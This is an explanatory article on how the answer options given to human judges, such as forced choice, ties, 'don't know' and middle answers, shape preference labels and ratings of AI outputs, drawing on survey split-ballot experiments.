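# How Answer Formats in Human Evaluation Shape Judgments of AI Outputs

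## Answer formats, mixed outputs and broken outputs

In human evaluation of AI, people judge what an AI system produces, such as a chatbot's reply, a summary, a piece of code or a picture. The judges may be paid labellers, specialists or members of the public, and most of them answer by pressing one of a few buttons. An answer format is the set of answers a judge may give and the way of giving them, such as one button, several boxes, a scale or an empty text field. Survey researchers have long known that the answer choices on a questionnaire change what people report. The choices given to judges of AI outputs can do the same, and the risk is greatest when none of them fits the output well.

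### Where the judgments go

Developers use many of these judgments to train models. In preference labelling, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers collect a large number of these choices and fit a reward model to them. The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, which is higher for answers that people would probably prefer. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher numbers. Lambert points out that the picked answer is often just better than the alternative, and that both may be wrong.

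Votes are also used to rank models. The best-known ranking comes from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models side by side and vote. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only blind votes count towards the public leaderboard.

Capability evaluation uses human judgments to measure what a system can do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gave models work tasks from 44 occupations and asked experts in each occupation to compare the results with a human professional's work, both unlabeled. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts rated 47.6% of the deliverables from Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer at the time, as better than or as good as the professional's. That figure combines wins and ties, so it depends on the experts having been able to record a tie.

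If the buttons push labellers towards one kind of answer, training on their judgments can build that bias into the model's behaviour. In a capability evaluation, the same bias distorts what people believe about the model without changing the model itself.

### The main formats

A closed question asks the judge to choose from a printed list, while an open question lets the judge answer in their own words. The simplest closed format is forced choice, in which the judge must pick one of the main answers. Some early labelling work at Anthropic used an 8-point scale from a strong preference for answer A to a strong preference for answer B. As Lambert notes, a scale with an even number of points has no middle, so a labeller who saw no difference still had to lean one way. Training then reduced the eight points to A or B.

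Besides "A is better" and "B is better", Chatbot Arena offers two opt-out answers, "tie" and "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) interprets "both are bad" as meaning that neither response meets the voter's own standard. In *RSI Arena* (2026), a four-day experiment with the same four choices, 159 of the 1,291 valid votes were ties and 129 were "both are bad", together more than a fifth.

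A select-all format lets the judge tick every answer that applies. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, uses a small version in which visitors see two outputs and mark either the sloppier one or both. Of 1,587 accepted votes, 378 marked both. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) analyses a fuller version, where the judge ticks every label they find reasonable for an item. These labels form the judge's response set.

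Rating scales assign a number to a single output. In Lambert's example, which runs from 1 to 5, a 5 means the answer is correct, clear and notably helpful, a 2 means it is "partially correct but confusing or incomplete", and a 1 means it is incorrect or unhelpful.

Free text, the open format, usually supplements other formats. The GDPval experts wrote detailed justifications for their verdicts. Patwardhan and colleagues used these to find that the Gemini and Grok models often promised a deliverable and then failed to provide it, which the verdicts alone would not have shown.

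Formats also differ in what the judge compares the output with. A relative judgment, such as "A is better", compares two outputs with each other, while an absolute judgment, such as a rating of 2, compares one output with a standard. Arena puts both kinds on one row of buttons. Judges who choose "both are bad" compare the answers with a standard, and those who choose any of the other three buttons compare the answers with each other.

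### Three awkward replies

Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* recommends that a closed list include all reasonable answers and that the answers not overlap. AI outputs can make a list break either rule. A hybrid output partly fits two or more categories, so categories that looked separate turn out to overlap. A degenerate output fails as an answer of any kind, and most lists have no option for it. Three invented replies illustrate these problems.

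In one example of a half-refusal, a user asks how to get into her late father's locked phone and how to copy the photos on it to a computer. The model writes that it cannot help with getting past a lock screen, then fully explains how to copy the photos.

In the price slip example, a pupil asks what an $80 coat costs after a 15% discount and a 20% tax. The model sets up the right calculation, 80 × 0.85 × 1.20, but works out 80 × 0.85 as 66 instead of 68, so it arrives at $79.20 instead of the correct $81.60.

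In the loop example, a hiker asks for a packing list, and the model repeats "Bring a warm layer for the evenings" until it reaches its maximum length and the text breaks off.

Models do get stuck in loops like this. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes "tight loops", in which a model repeats a short phrase word for word until it reaches its length limit. Researchers have studied such repetition since the early language models. It grew milder as training data improved and models got larger, but *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) recounts that it returned in severe form with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer.

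Whether an output counts as hybrid depends partly on the list of answers available. The half-refusal falls between "complied" and "refused", but it fits "partly complied" if the list includes that option. Whether the price slip counts as hybrid depends similarly on how much of the output is judged at once. Lambert describes two kinds of training label for worked solutions. One marks the whole solution by its final answer, so the price slip gets the same label as a wrong guess. The other marks each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, so the set-up is marked "correct" and the bad multiplication "incorrect", which leaves little that is mixed.

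The table shows which answers each format allows for the three replies when the judge sees one reply at a time. The printed labels are "complied" and "refused" for the half-refusal and the loop, and "correct" and "incorrect" for the price slip.

| Format | Half-refusal | Price slip | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | "Complied" or "refused", each half true | "Incorrect", with no credit for the method | "Complied" or "refused", neither of them true |
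| Forced choice plus "not sure" | "Not sure", from a judge who may have no doubts at all | "Incorrect", or "not sure" as a kind of protest | "Not sure", again without any real doubt |
| Select-all | Both boxes | Both boxes, if the instructions let a label cover part of a reply | No box, which looks like a skipped question |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | Probably 2 or 3 | 1 for the result, 2 with credit for the method | 1 |
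| Free text | "Won't unlock the phone, explains the copying" | "Right method, slip in the first product" | "Repeats one sentence" |

A rating scale can accommodate any output, but it can hide differences between outputs with the same score. The looping reply and the reply with the price error could both get a 1, although the second needs only one correction and the first has almost no content to correct. Free text preserves that difference, but someone has to read and sort the comments.

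Side-by-side comparison removes part of the problem, because a judge who sees the half-refusal next to a flat refusal can prefer one without deciding what to call it. It stops helping when both replies are loops. A forced choice between them is close to random, but the resulting label looks the same as one from a careful reading of two good answers. Some broken outputs never reach a judge. In *RSI Arena*, when a model's answer ended in the middle of its reasoning, the software closed the reasoning and let the model write a final answer, so the voters saw a repaired reply.

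### Five meanings of one button

Judges can press a single opt-out button for at least five reasons: they cannot tell which answer is right, they find two outputs equal, they think both outputs fail, they see that several labels fit, or they see that none does.

"I cannot tell" differs from the rest because it concerns the judge. A labeller who does not know how a discount and a tax combine might press "not sure" on the price slip, but a minute with a calculator would change the answer. If a labeller presses the same button on the half-refusal because both labels fit, more study would not change that answer. Equality and joint failure are also easy to confuse, because two excellent answers and two loops can both be marked as a tie, although only the loops mean the model needs fixing.

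No common format has a separate button for each thing a voter might mean. Arena separates a tie from "both are bad" but doesn't record doubt. LMArena, as the company then called itself, told visitors there was no pressure to vote if they were unsure. *SlopBench* counts every "both" as a draw in its ratings, so a visitor who found both texts sloppy affected the scores in the same way as one who simply saw no difference between them.

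Instructions can fix the meaning of an answer option. Guerdan and colleagues consider a task with the answers "Yes" and "No" and add "Maybe", which raters must choose whenever they find both of the others reasonable. Without that rule, raters would also choose "Maybe" when they were unsure which answer was right, and nobody reading the data could tell which they meant.

### From votes to scores

Reward models and leaderboards both need a way to turn a pile of pairwise choices into numbers. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor one score, s, and ties the chance of a win to the gap between two scores:

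P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

Equal scores give exp(0) = 1, and so a chance of one half. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) looked at two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 on Chatbot Arena. Results against shared opponents put the larger model about 0.42 above the smaller, which gives it a 1/(1 + exp(−0.42)), or 60.3%, chance of winning. The larger model won 64.7% of the 7,797 direct contests that ended with a winner, so the formula is only a useful approximation.

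The predicted chance that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves each prediction unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero and no level at which an answer becomes acceptable. This does limited harm on a leaderboard, because a model that often loops will lose to others and rank low. But a reward model learns from answers to the same prompt, and if both answers are loops, the label records which one won but not how bad they were. The basic formula also has no place for a tie. Researchers can drop ties, count each as half a win for each side, or add a term for them, as Bakshi and colleagues do in some of their tests.

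### Testing a format, and what "accurate" means

The standard way to find out whether a format changes answers is a split-ballot experiment. Researchers randomly divide a sample of people into two halves and give each half a different version of the same question. Random assignment means the groups otherwise differ only by sampling error, so a clear difference in their answers must come from the question. NORC, an American survey organisation, reports an example in *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* (2024). One group reported their time on social media using a scale that ran from "½ hour or less" to more than two and a half hours. The other group's scale ran from two and a half hours or less to more than four and a half. The people with the lower scale reported less use. Someone could run the same test on the half-refusal by showing it to 400 labellers and offering "partly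 complied" as an answer to a random 200 of them.

Such an experiment shows that the format matters, but telling which version came closer to the truth also requires some idea of what an accurate judgment would be.

Some outputs can be checked against a known correct answer. If a coat costs $81.60, a judge who marks $79.20 as correct has made a mistake, however confident the reply sounded. Such mistakes are common enough that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating preference data like the labels in a mathematical dataset, because labellers may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. For outputs that can be checked, researchers can score each answer format by how often it leads judges to the right verdict.

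Much AI output has no single right answer to check it against. Lambert contrasts the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer, with a choice between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which is a matter of taste. Guerdan and colleagues add cases where the criterion is loose, so that careful raters can differ over whether a comment is toxic and more than one rating is correct. Evaluators usually treat the majority's rating as the truth, which means they are measuring agreement with the majority. Even the experts in GDPval, with an hour for each comparison, agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

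In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) borrow tests from survey research to check whether preference labels reflect genuine preferences. A genuine preference should stay the same on a later day and when the question is reworded without changing its meaning, and it should fit the person's other views and actual choices. These tests can expose an answer that someone gave only because the form required one, but they are worse at detecting a stable misunderstanding. A labeller who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass the repeat test every time, despite misreading the question.

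People can disagree about whether the model should have refused, but anyone can check that the half-refusal contains both a refusal and instructions for copying photos. A judge with two buttons who presses "refused" has read the reply correctly, but the recorded answer is inaccurate because it leaves out the instructions.

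## Survey experiments on open and closed questions

Survey researchers have used split-ballot experiments to measure how a list of answers affects people's responses, giving the list to only half of the sample. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published the best-known of these experiments in an article in 1979 and a book in 1981. Their questions were about work, children and politics, but someone choosing an answer from a card is in much the same position as a labeller choosing from a row of buttons.

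### One question in two forms

*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes the first experiment, in which interviewers asked one group "What would you most prefer in a job?" and recorded whatever people said. They asked the other group to choose from five answers on a card. Of the people given the card, 59.1% chose important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment, 17.2% chances for advancement, 12.4% high income, 7.2% no danger of being fired and 3.0% short hours. Only about 1% gave an answer that wasn't on the card.

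In the open version, nearly 60% of the answers fell outside those five categories. People mentioned pleasant work, good conditions or liking the job. Pay and job security drew almost the same shares as on the card, but promotion fell from 17.2% to 1.8%. "Stimulating work", the nearest match for accomplishment, got 21.3%.

Part of the gap on accomplishment may come from how answers are sorted into categories. "Accomplishment" is the only option on the card for someone who wants to enjoy their work. Three of the open categories, stimulating work (21.3%), liking the job (17.0%) and pleasant work (15.4%), add up to 53.7%, close to the card's 59.1% for accomplishment. The gap on promotion is harder to explain this way, because the card's wording and the open category mean nearly the same thing.

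Schuman and Presser also asked people what is the most important thing for children to learn to prepare them for life. Among respondents who were given a list of answers, 61.5% chose "to think for themselves", compared with 4.6% who gave that answer without a list.

Pew Research Center's *Republicans Want More Conservative Direction for GOP* (2008) includes a similar test. Two days after that year's US presidential election, interviewers began telephoning 1,500 people who had voted. They asked 744 of them, "What one issue mattered most to you in deciding how you voted for president?" They asked the other 756 which of five issues mattered most, reading the five in random order. The table gives the percentages next to those from the national exit poll, which used the same five issues.

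| Issue | List of five | Exit poll (list) | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 58 | 63 | 35 |
| Iraq war | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Health care | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Terrorism | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Energy policy | 6 | 7 | under 0.5 |
| Anything else | 8 | not given | 43 |
| Don't know | 2 | not given | 7 |

Each half had a margin of error of 4 points, so the 23-point gap on the economy is far too large to be due to chance. The close match between the results from Pew's list and the exit poll shows that the same list produces similar answers in both polls, but this would also happen if the list distorted both in the same way.

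In 1987 Schuman and Jacqueline Scott published two experiments in *Science* with lists that were further from what people would say unprompted. One asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Of those who answered in their own words, about 2% named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion or pollution. The closed version listed those four problems and told people they could name a different one. Even so, 60% chose one of the four, and nearly a third chose public schools.

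The other experiment asked about important changes in the nation or the world. Schaeffer and Presser (2003) note in *The Science of Asking Questions* that many people picked the invention of the computer when it was on the list, but few mentioned it in the open version.

### How a list changes the answer

Recognising an answer is easier than thinking of one. Schaeffer and Presser give this and the extra time spent on each item as likely reasons why people leave out fewer events when they use a checklist. A voter who cared about energy policy may not have thought of it during a telephone call. If so, the 6% who chose it from the list may be closer to the truth than the near-zero share who named it without one. But checklists also seem to increase reports of events from outside the period in question, so some of the extra answers are mistakes.

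People also use a list of answers to work out what the question means. Schaeffer and Presser describe how respondents infer why someone is asking and what would count as an acceptable answer. A person asked about important changes might think only of wars and elections until a list shows that inventions count too. In *Response alternatives*, Schwarz et al. (1990) likewise compare open and closed questions by the information respondents draw from them.

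The wording of each answer also matters. In January 2002, according to its *Questionnaire design*, Pew Research Center asked whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 34% chose foreign policy. When interviewers replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", which is one part of it, 52% chose that option. Logically, a part should not attract more people than the whole. Labellers may likewise choose a vivid button such as "refuses to answer" more often than a broad one such as "unhelpful", even if the first is a special case of the second.

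People give an answer less often when it is missing from the list, even if they are free to give it, and inviting other answers only partly corrects this. Pew's interviewers accepted unlisted issues but did not invite them, and 8% of voters named one, compared with 43% of those asked the open question. Schuman and Scott did invite other answers, and about four in ten people gave one. That share is much higher than Pew's, but their list left out nearly everything people usually name, and more than nine in ten people gave an unlisted answer in the open version.

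Adding an "other" box to "complied" and "refused" lets labellers classify a half-refusal correctly, but they have to decide that neither listed answer is good enough and then write a better one. Many will choose "refused" instead. A low count in the "other" box is therefore weak evidence that the listed answers cover the outputs.

### The bias of open questions

When a question doesn't list possible answers, people report what comes to mind first and what they can easily put into words. Schaeffer and Presser point out that people asked about health practitioners tend to think of doctors and forget the rest. Earlier questions can also influence answers. Pew Research Center found that people were much more likely to mention a topic in an open answer if a closed question had just raised it, which is a good reason to put the open question first.

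The wording of an open question can also unintentionally rule out answers. Schuman and Presser make this point in a passage that Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) quotes, and they see no way to find such hidden limits except by comparing open and closed versions. Pew's open question, for example, asked for an "issue". Trust in one candidate over the other isn't quite an issue, but 9% of voters still mentioned a candidate. Others who voted mainly on trust may have looked for an issue to name.

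Another objection is that open questions measure how articulate people are rather than what they think. The political scientist John Geer tested this twice. In *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, Geer (1988) used open questions from the Center for Political Studies in the United States and found that almost everyone answered them. The few who did not seemed to lack interest in the particular question rather than the ability to answer questions of that kind. This rules out the crudest version of the objection, that less articulate people cannot answer open questions at all, but it does not show that they answer as fully as fluent people, since a one-word reply also counts as an answer.

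The other test was an experiment on whether open answers reflect people's important concerns or just superficial ones. In *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (1991), Geer concluded that on balance they reflect important concerns. He also argued that closed questions had taken over because open answers were harder and more expensive to code and analyse, not because they measured opinion badly.

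Geer's results are encouraging for the use of comments in AI evaluation, but voters have usually had their concerns for months, while a labeller forms a view of a reply in a minute or two. A labeller who writes "wrong total" about the price slip may have noticed that the method was right and not bothered to mention it. Someone who never looked at the method could write the same comment. A closed question about the method would distinguish the two cases.

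### Rankings and trends

If lists raise the share of some answers and reliance on memory raises the share of others, the percentages from either form are hard to take at face value. Schuman and Scott concluded that neither form reliably gives even the order of the answers. Listing an unusual answer can move it to the top, as happened with public schools. Without a list, something people care about can rank low because it doesn't come to mind.

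They thought that both forms could still track change over time. If the wording stays the same, its bias should affect both surveys about equally and mostly disappear from the difference between them. Pew Research Center asked its open question after both the 2004 and 2008 elections. When every issue a voter named is counted, not just the first, mentions of the economy or jobs rose from 14% to 38%, while mentions of Iraq or the war fell from 27% to 6%. These changes show that voters' attention had moved, even if the true level of concern in either year is unknown.

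A fixed list of answers cannot capture a new concern. Schuman and Presser give this as one reason to keep some open questions, and they call dropping them entirely "a serious mistake". If an update made a chatbot start looping, raters could not record it on a form that offered only "complied" and "refused".

Survey analysts often distrust overall percentages but expect the effect of the question to cancel out when they compare groups, such as men and women, just as they do when they compare years. Kalton and Schuman found that this assumption is often reasonable, but not always. In the jobs experiment, men valued pay and advancement more than women did when the question was closed, but there was no such difference when it was open. In two later experiments, people with more education were less likely to choose job security from the list, but the open answers showed no clear pattern by education.

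Pew's figures show a similar pattern. When given the list, 68% of Obama voters and 46% of McCain voters chose the economy, a gap of 22 points. When asked the open question, 50% and 18% named it, a gap of 32 points. The subgroups are too small to be sure that the gap really changed, but the list could plausibly have narrowed it. On the open question, 8% of McCain voters named taxes or redistribution, more than named Iraq or health care, and the closest option to taxes on the list was "the economy".

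Comparisons between AI models depend on errors cancelling in the same way. Suppose one model always either complies or refuses, while another often partly complies. A form that offers only "complied" and "refused" will record the first model's behavior almost perfectly and the second's badly. Subtracting one refusal rate from the other does not cancel the error, because nearly all of it is in the second model's rate. Using the same form for every model is therefore not enough to make the comparison fair.

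### Which form is right

When two versions of a factual question produce different results, at least one result must be wrong. Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment in which interviewers asked whether a family's income was above each of a series of amounts. When the amounts went up from $5,000, 37.5% of families reported incomes of $15,000 or more, compared with 63.7% when the amounts went down from $25,000. Pay slips or tax records could in principle show which figure was more accurate.

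Researchers have no such records for opinions. They can only compare the answers to different versions of a question with each other, which tests consistency rather than validity. A large difference shows that the answers are sensitive to the form of the question, while a small one gives some reassurance. Schuman, who had run many of the experiments himself, wrote with Kalton that this kind of research "usually fails to identify which is the best question form".

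Researchers can indirectly test whether the open or closed version of a question is more valid by checking whether the answers relate to other things about people as a theory predicts. If the theory says that people with insecure jobs value security more, the version that shows this more clearly looks better. But a prediction may fail because the theory is wrong, or succeed because of the way the researchers asked all their questions. Using this kind of indirect evidence, Schuman and Presser argued that a well-made closed question is sometimes more valid than an open one. More than twenty years later, Schaeffer and Presser still found that many comparisons, including those between checklists and open questions, did not clearly show which approach was best, or even what "best" meant.

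Whether the price slip's total is right is a factual judgment of an AI output, like the answer to the income question, while whether the half-refusal was a good reply is an opinion. Many rating tasks mix the two, as do the questions Kalton and Schuman describe, such as whether your health is excellent, good, fair or poor. These questions concern facts, but people answer with an evaluation, and the answers often match the facts poorly. A rating for "helpful and correct" has the same problem. If evaluators ask about correctness separately, they can at least check that part.

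### Building the list from open answers

The usual remedy is to begin with an open pilot. Researchers ask a small sample to answer in their own words, sort the answers into categories, and use the most common categories as the closed options in the main survey. The main survey is then easy to process, and its options come from respondents rather than the researchers' guesses.

The original answer card in the jobs experiment might have been a bad one, so Schuman and Presser rebuilt it from the categories in the open answers, while keeping the answers they needed for theoretical reasons. They then ran the comparison twice more. The new list still covered only 58% of the open answers, and the open and closed versions still differed on the five categories they had in common.

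Some of the shortfall arises because closed lists are short. People's answers spread over many small categories, but Pew Research Center advises offering no more than four or five choices in most cases, especially on the telephone, where people have to remember them. Labellers can see their choices, so they could probably manage a few more. But even a longer or better-chosen list would still remind people of answers and lead them to infer what counts as one.

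The pilot also shifts some of the judgment from the respondent to the coder. The coder has to decide whether "I like a challenge" belongs under stimulating work or accomplishment, and may misread what the respondent meant. Two coders sorting comments on the half-refusal could disagree about whether "mostly unhelpful" means "refused" or "partly complied". If they do, the closed list will have the same ambiguity.

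A pilot of ordinary size will readily turn up a common hybrid such as the half-refusal, but it can easily miss a rare degenerate output such as a loop. If one output in 200 is a loop, a pilot of 100 randomly chosen outputs has about a 61% chance of containing none, since (199/200)^100 ≈ 0.61. An evaluator would need roughly 600 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It is more efficient to search for broken outputs deliberately and add them to the pilot.

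In *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments*, Singer and Couper (2017) recommend keeping open questions in the main survey as well. They build on the random probe, proposed by Schuman in 1966, in which interviewers ask a random selection of people to explain their answer to a closed question. The explanations represent the whole sample because the selection is random, and researchers have far fewer to read than if everyone were asked.

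Probes can reveal misunderstandings that a list of answers would miss. In one study, Singer and Couper asked people whether researchers could use the technical data that a web survey collects automatically. They had explained that they never tracked anyone's browsing, but many people's open answers showed that they still worried about tampering with their computers. Similarly, an evaluator could ask for a short reason after one in every twenty "refused" labels. If several labellers wrote that the model had explained how to copy the photos, the evaluator would know that the list needed another button.

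## Experiments on adding "don't know", a middle answer or no choice

Besides adding an answer that fits, researchers can improve a list by adding an opt-out answer, so that people don't have to choose something they don't believe. Survey researchers have tested such answers since the 1940s, and marketing researchers have run similar experiments in which shoppers may buy nothing. Opt-outs shrink the sample, but they change the split between the main answers only if the people who opt out would have answered differently from everyone else.

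### How many people take "don't know"

Interviewers usually accept "don't know" from anyone who volunteers it, but they do not offer it. Schuman and Presser compared this standard form with two others. A quasi-filter lists "no opinion" among the answers. A full filter is a separate question, "Do you have an opinion on this?", and only people who say yes go on to the main question.

In an example from Effortmark's review of their book, interviewers asked whether the local courts dealt too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals, and 6.8% of people said they didn't know. When the question ended with "or don't you have enough information about the courts to say?", 29.0% chose that answer. Kalton and Schuman report that full filters typically raised the share of "don't knows" by 20 to 25 points. George Bishop and colleagues found similar increases, though the increase was much smaller for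 a very familiar topic and much larger for an unfamiliar one.

Some people who opt out really have nothing to report. Schuman and Presser asked about two proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, and about 30% of people gave an opinion. Listing "no opinion" as an answer cut this to 10% or less. The researchers thought people had guessed what the law was about and then answered sensibly based on their guess. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues ask about invented topics and use response times to help infer whether people answer at random or work out a meaning first. Labellers could easily do either. For example, someone grading code that uses an unfamiliar library may guess what its functions do and grade the code based on that guess.

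Schuman and Presser also compared only the people who gave an opinion. The split between the main answers was usually about the same with and without the filter, but the links between one opinion and another were a little less stable. Krosnick (2002) reports in *The Causes of No-Opinion Responses to Attitude Measures in Surveys* that the filter changed these links significantly in three of more than 20 experiments, strengthening two and weakening one.

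Adding a "don't know" option can appear to change results more than it does if the "don't knows" stay in the total. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, asked 4,810 Americans online whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and offered a random half of the respondents a "don't know" option. Average support was 67.3% without the option and 58.8% with it. But 15% of the answers in the group offered the option were "don't know" or, very rarely, a skipped question. Among the answers that took a side, support was only about one point higher with the option, which could easily be chance. Ties can affect win rates for AI models in the same way. If a model wins 45% of all votes and 20% are ties, it has won 56% of the votes that picked a winner.

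### Empty answers or skipped work

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's opinions on well-known issues changed haphazardly from one interview to the next. He concluded that some of them had no opinion and were in effect answering at random. If he was right, offering a "don't know" option should remove these random answers and leave more reliable ones.

Jon Krosnick, a psychologist who studies surveys, gives a different explanation. Working out what you think takes effort, and people who don't want to make that effort settle for an answer that seems good enough, which is called satisficing. "Don't know" is one of the easiest answers to settle for, so someone who chooses it may have an opinion they could have reported after a little more thought.

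Both accounts predict that more people will choose "don't know" when it is listed, and that people with less education or knowledge will choose it most. Such people are more likely both to lack an opinion and to find the question hard work. To separate the accounts, researchers need to test predictions on which the two differ.

*The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick et al., 2002) used nine experiments from three household surveys, in which only some people were offered a "no opinion" option. If the option stops people without an opinion from answering at random, the remaining answers should be more consistent over time and respond more strongly to what the question says. If people mainly use it to save effort, known as satisficing, answer quality should not improve, and people should choose the option more when they are tired or not trying. The results favoured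 satisficing. Answer quality was about the same with and without the option, and people chose it more often late in the survey and when they had put in little effort.

In one test of answer quality that Krosnick describes, interviewers told people about a programme to prevent oil spills and asked if they would pay a certain amount for it in extra tax. The amount varied at random. Fewer people agreed at higher prices, and the price made just as much difference whether or not "no opinion" was available. If many people had answered at random when they couldn't choose "no opinion", the price would have made less difference in that group. A small number of random answers would be hard to detect, however, because if one answer in ten were random, the effect of price would shrink by only a tenth.

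Another way to separate the accounts is to ask people who chose "no opinion" for an opinion anyway. Mikael Gilljam and Donald Granberg did this with three questions about nuclear power, in a study that Krosnick reviews. On the first question, 15% chose "no opinion". The other two did not offer that option, and most of the 15% took a side on them. Their answers correctly predicted 76% of their votes in a referendum on nuclear power, compared with 94% for everyone else.

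If coin flips would predict about half of the votes, 76% is too high for a group with no opinions and too low for a group that had opinions and was only saving effort. The group could have been a mixture. If a share q had opinions that predicted votes as well as everyone else's (94%) and the rest guessed, then 0.94q + 0.50(1 − q) = 0.76, which gives q ≈ 0.59. The 76% could also mean that nearly everyone in the group had a weak opinion.

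Krosnick attributes the vast majority of "no opinion" answers to ambivalence, unclear questions, satisficing and fear of embarrassment, rather than a complete lack of opinion. Some of the studies he reviews don't fit this conclusion well. In one survey that separated the reasons, 61% of the answers without an opinion were "no opinion", 34% were "not sure" or "it depends", and 5% came from people who couldn't express their view. But people might also say "I have no opinion" to avoid thinking about the question.

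Schaeffer and Presser raise a problem for the argument that offering "don't know" prevents haphazard answers. Converse's respondents gave such answers even though his questions had full filters and interviewers had told them that not everyone was expected to have an opinion.

### Where "don't know" makes the most difference

Elkjær and Wlezien thought earlier research had overlooked differences among people and among topics. They reasoned that people who are forced to guess will choose each side about equally often, which pulls the result towards 50–50. The pull should be strongest among poorly informed people and on obscure issues. If people instead opt out to avoid the effort of answering, as satisficing suggests, there should be no such pull, because their opinions would be much like everyone else's.

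On the estate tax, 38.5% chose "don't know" when they could, the highest share for any of the eight policies. Poorly informed people, who had answered at most one of five factual questions about politics correctly, split almost evenly over whether to keep the tax when they didn't have that option. When they did, only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep it. The option also shifted this group by 7.2 points on the court decision that had legalised abortion and by 5.6 points on an infrastructure law. Well-informed people hardly moved on any of these three issues. But on capital gains tax, border security and vaccine mandates, the poorly informed group did not shift in the predicted direction.

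These shifts were big enough to affect comparisons between well-informed and poorly informed people. On infrastructure and abortion, adding "don't know" reversed which group appeared more supportive.

People who could say "don't know" were also more confident in the answers they did give, by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Elkjær and Wlezien see this as evidence against satisficing, but it is weaker evidence than the shifts in opinion. If the least confident people opt out, average confidence rises even if nobody becomes more sure. People whose opinions take effort to work out are probably less confident too, so satisficing could produce the same result.

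Labellers often resemble the poorly informed group, for example when they judge medical advice without medical training. If they have to guess, two models will look closer in quality than they are. But judging one output after another is tiring, so labellers may also choose "not sure" when they could have answered. An evaluator can check for this by showing the outputs in random order. If "not sure" then becomes more common towards the end of a shift, tiredness is a likely cause, since the later outputs are no harder on average.

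Letting people skip a question is a poor substitute for offering "don't know". The researchers told everyone in the online survey that they could skip questions, but the half who weren't offered "don't know" skipped only 10 of 19,240. A low skip rate on a labelling form is therefore weak evidence that the labellers were sure of their answers.

A strongly worded opt-out can have the opposite problem, because some people with a reasonable opinion may not give it. Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz, whose work Krosnick also reviews, found that such wording made people expect harder follow-up questions that required more knowledge. An instruction such as "answer only if you are certain" could discourage careful labellers from answering while doing little to stop careless ones.

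### Middle answers

A middle answer lets people take a position between the main ones. Schuman and Presser asked whether US foreign aid was too high or too low, and offered only some people "the right amount". The others could give that answer only by volunteering it. Listing the middle answer raised its share by 10 to 20 points in their experiments. Kalton, Roberts and Holt (1980) ran six split-ballot tests in *The Effects of Offering a Middle Response Option with Opinion Questions*. Kalton and Schuman report increases of 15 to 49 points in that series.

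Experiments have given different results on whether adding a middle answer changes the balance between the remaining answers. In Schuman and Presser's experiments, the middle answer drew from both sides in proportion to their size, so the balance stayed the same. In two of three comparable experiments by Kalton and colleagues, the balance changed. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that adding "tie" will preserve the balance of votes between two models.

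A split-ballot experiment also cannot show why people choose the middle answer. They may hold a middle position, which the shorter list would not let them express. They may lean one way and choose the middle to save effort. Or they may have no opinion, since "neither agree nor disagree" is also true of someone who has never thought about the subject.

Sturgis, Roberts and Smith tested this last possibility in *Middle alternatives revisited* by asking people what they had meant. In 2008, interviewers in Britain asked each of 3,113 people one of three questions, about the European Commission's performance, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Anyone who chose the "neither" answer then had to say whether they had no opinion or an opinion "right in the middle". Those who said they meant something else explained in their own words.

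The researchers sorted these explanations and found that 79% of the "neither" answers about the Commission meant "no opinion", as did 84% of those about nanotechnology and 69% of those about modified food. Only 18%, 13% and 26%, respectively, were real middle positions. The researchers had deliberately chosen topics that few people cared about, so the "no opinion" shares would probably be lower for a familiar topic.

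People who said "neither" to hide a lack of opinion were generally more interested in politics or science than those who openly said "don't know". Laziness does not easily explain this. Sturgis and colleagues suggest that interested people feel they ought to have an opinion and are embarrassed to admit they don't. Paid labellers may have a stronger reason to hide doubt, since they might worry that answering "not sure" makes them look unqualified.

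Listing "don't know" next to "neither" did not solve the problem. In a new sample, "don't know" became 7 points more common on the Commission question, but the share of "neither" answers stayed the same. The researchers recommend keeping a middle answer, because some people hold middle positions, and asking those who choose it what they mean. They also suggest giving it a clearer label.

The label on a middle answer can affect how many people choose it. Schaeffer and Presser cite an experiment on capital punishment in which more people chose the middle answer when it was labelled "ambivalent" than when it was labelled "neutral". A labeller who likes the copying instructions in the half-refusal but dislikes the refusal is ambivalent rather than neutral, so "good in some ways, bad in others" would describe her view better than "neither good nor bad", which could also apply to a dull but harmless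 reply.

### When shoppers can choose nothing

Shoppers can leave without buying anything, but many studies of product choice require people to pick a product. In *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003), Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson tested whether this requirement affects which products people choose. They compared choices among the same products with and without a no-choice option, which let people decline them all.

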